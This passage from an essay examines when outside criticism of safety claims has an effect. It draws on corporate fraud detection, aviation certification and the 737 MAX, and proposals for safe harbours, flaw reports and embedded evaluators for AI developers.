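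These shares cover only detected frauds. The same economists later tried to estimate how much fraud goes undetected by studying companies that had to hire new auditors after theirs, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002. The new auditors had good reason to examine closely what Arthur Andersen had approved. From the additional fraud that came out, the economists estimated that only about a third of corporate fraud is normally detected. If the undetected frauds differ from the rest, for instance because no employee knew enough to report them, the table overstates how well employees expose fraud.

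### Testing the usual conditions

People who work on disclosure often say that criticism has an effect when others can reproduce it, when it comes with a deadline, when an institution can compel a reply, when a journalist or litigant takes it up, and when the critic is protected. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

A vendor's engineer can usually reproduce a software flaw by running the attack. AI models are less predictable. If an attack works once in 20 tries, an engineer who tries it five times will see nothing 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and may close the report as mistaken. The finder needs to say which version of the model they used, with what settings, and how often the attack failed. Companies can also ignore findings that are easy to check. Anybody could repeat Stein-Perlman's reading of the system cards, but there is little sign that a company changed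 a conclusion because of it.

The evidence for deadlines is better, at least for secret flaws. CERT/CC has long told vendors that it will normally publish a flaw after 45 days, and Google's security team Project Zero generally allows 90. Arora and colleagues measured the effect of publication, not of the warning before it, but their results suggest why such a threat would be credible. AI developers face no similar deadline for answering critics. California's SB 53 sets a deadline for publishing a model report, but not for replying to its readers.

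The share of frauds found by people with a duty to look rose from 35% to just over half after Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, which suggests that it helps to have a body that can compel a reply. But the law passed just after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, when auditors and regulators would have been more suspicious anyway, so it can't explain the whole rise. Courts clearly mattered to Randy Whitfield, who got NHTSA's Tesla data only by suing, and to the subpostmasters. Having the power is not enough, since the FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX in December 2018 but didn't. Such power has rarely been used over AI so far, with only one binding action among 211 findings.

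Journalists uncovered about one fraud in seven, and they also brought several of the findings in the earlier cases to people who could act. Because journalists gain most from big stories, a finding about a famous company that can be explained in one sentence has a good chance of being covered, while a wrong hazard classification does not if nobody has died yet.

The case for protecting employees who speak out rests largely on what happens to those who lack protection. Dyck and colleagues report that 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties significantly changed. The researchers could not count employees who expected the same treatment and kept quiet.

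Critics also need a claim to criticise, a condition missing from the usual list. *Unmitigated?* (2026) counts which AI risks large companies publicly acknowledge. Of the world's 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none, and the estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62%. Companies that develop general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination far more often (85%) than misalignment (15%), and almost no company acknowledged the risks that experts judged most severe. An outsider can still argue that a company has overlooked something, but it is much harder to hold a company to an assurance it has never given.

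### Safe harbours and flaw reports for AI

Someone who tests an AI model without permission may break the developer's terms of service. The developer can close the tester's account, and the tester may worry about being sued under US computer access or copyright laws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. They also asked developers to promise not to suspend these testers' accounts, with an independent body deciding who qualifies if the company does not want to.

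*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by a larger group that Longpre also led, went further. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes that accept reports about more than security, and a centre that passes each report to every developer whose model might share the flaw. The centre would resemble CERT/CC. It is more necessary for AI in one respect, because a prompt that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's model too.

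Companies and governments had adopted parts of this by late 2026:

- Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outsiders for ways around their safeguards. OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for a single prompt that would get past its biological safeguards on ten questions, but only to people it had accepted, and a nondisclosure agreement covered what they found.
- HackerOne, a company that runs such reward schemes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. It protects a tester only if the company that owns the system has adopted it.
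- The US Copyright Office declined in 2024 to recommend a copyright exemption for research into AI's trustworthiness. No general safe harbour for AI testing seems to have become US law since.
- SB 53 protects employees whose job is to deal with the gravest safety incidents. It also lets members of the public report such incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

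Most of these measures suit people who break into systems, and none requires a company to respond to a reader who has found a gap in its argument.

Appointed evaluators have made more progress. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for giving them employee-like access inside companies, usually in the company's own offices, and dates the first such assessment to METR's work in March 2026. Nuclear power, banking, and food and drug manufacturing already have inspectors on site. Several heads of AI companies called for embedding evaluators in September. More than 100 people then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose what access they had. The letter also calls for several organisations at each company, all free to say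 where they disagree.

The Belfer Center researchers reached a related conclusion by comparing AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, for the company's response and repair, and for checking that the repair happened. Such procedures would also produce the records that their own study lacked. If companies had to log every finding and what they did about it, researchers could count how many of the 154 findings companies had fixed without announcing it.

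### Whether documents carry enough knowledge

In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), John Downer, who studies how regulators assess dangerous technologies, gives a reason to doubt how much anyone can judge from documents. He begins with a test in which engineers fire dead birds from a cannon into a running jet engine. The FAA sets the speed at 200 knots. Critics wanted 250, the fastest that aircraft may normally fly at low altitude. The FAA replied that a faster bird would be an easier test, because at 200 knots each blade cuts off and absorbs the heaviest slice. The Air Line Pilots Association doubted that anyone had proved this.

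Deciding who is right takes the judgement of people who have worked with such blades for years, because no rule settles it. Much of what they know is tacit, meaning they cannot fully write it down. Engineers accept that an aircraft could pass every test and still be unsafe. The FAA's own staff have too little of this experience, so the agency appoints engineers employed by the manufacturers to check compliance for it. The agency had about three of these engineers for each member of its certification staff in 1980 and 11 in 1992. By 1993, according to a congressional watchdog, they were doing 90% to 95% of the regulatory work.

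Downer concludes that the FAA regulates people rather than machines. It learns who is careful and who only sounds convincing, partly from gossip among engineers. If he is right, a reader on a mailing list is worse off than the regulator because they have neither the engineers' experience nor the gossip.

*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2017) extends the argument to the calculations. Since no test can run long enough to demonstrate one failure in a billion hours, engineers test the parts and multiply their failure rates. If each of two independent computers fails once in 10,000 flights, both should fail together once in 100 million. But if one failure in 100 has a cause the computers share, such as a bad power supply, they will fail together about once in a million flights, a hundred times as often. Someone has to judge how independent the parts are, and Downer thinks neither tests nor models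 can settle that with the certainty required. He attributes the safety of airliners to long service with designs that change slowly. Reactors are too few and too varied to provide such a record, and his book *Rational Accidents* extends the doubt to other technologies said to be ultra-reliable.

Some historians of engineering find this too pessimistic. Edward Constant points out that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer agrees, but replies that reactors and airliners must meet a higher standard.

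Another reply uses Harry Collins and Robert Evans's distinction between doing a field's work and being able to discuss it. Downer himself argues that FAA staff can discuss the work, and that this is enough to tell a sound engineer from an unsound one. Some outsiders can discuss it too, and a few, such as Lemme, have done it. Critics of Collins and Evans, among them Sheila Jasanoff, object that this distinction still lets insiders decide which knowledge is relevant. One of Downer's examples supports the critics. People in aviation define a safe aircraft as one that doesn't crash, yet about 80% of American airline accidents are survivable. Campaigners for smoke hoods and rear-facing seats have struggled to be heard because their proposals don't prevent crashes.

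Downer's argument is also about showing that a system is safe, which critics rarely try to do. They need to find only one false step to show that an argument for safety fails. Lemme could not have certified the 737 MAX from his blog, but he could see that one vane was not enough for a function whose failure he considered hazardous. Boeing's engineers had ample tacit knowledge, yet when one of them asked about a false reading, a colleague gave the wrong answer. Downer had also noted in 2009 that commercial pressures might affect manufacturers' tolerance for risk, and outsiders can ask about those pressures without tacit knowledge of the engineering.

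In AI, insiders may have less of an advantage over outsiders on the most important question, which is how likely a catastrophic failure is. Developers know far more than anyone else about how they trained their models and how those models score. But Downer thinks airliners became trustworthy through decades of service with slowly changing designs, and AI developers replace their models every few months. When an engineer at an AI company says that a catastrophic failure is extremely unlikely, there is no long record of similar models to check the estimate against.
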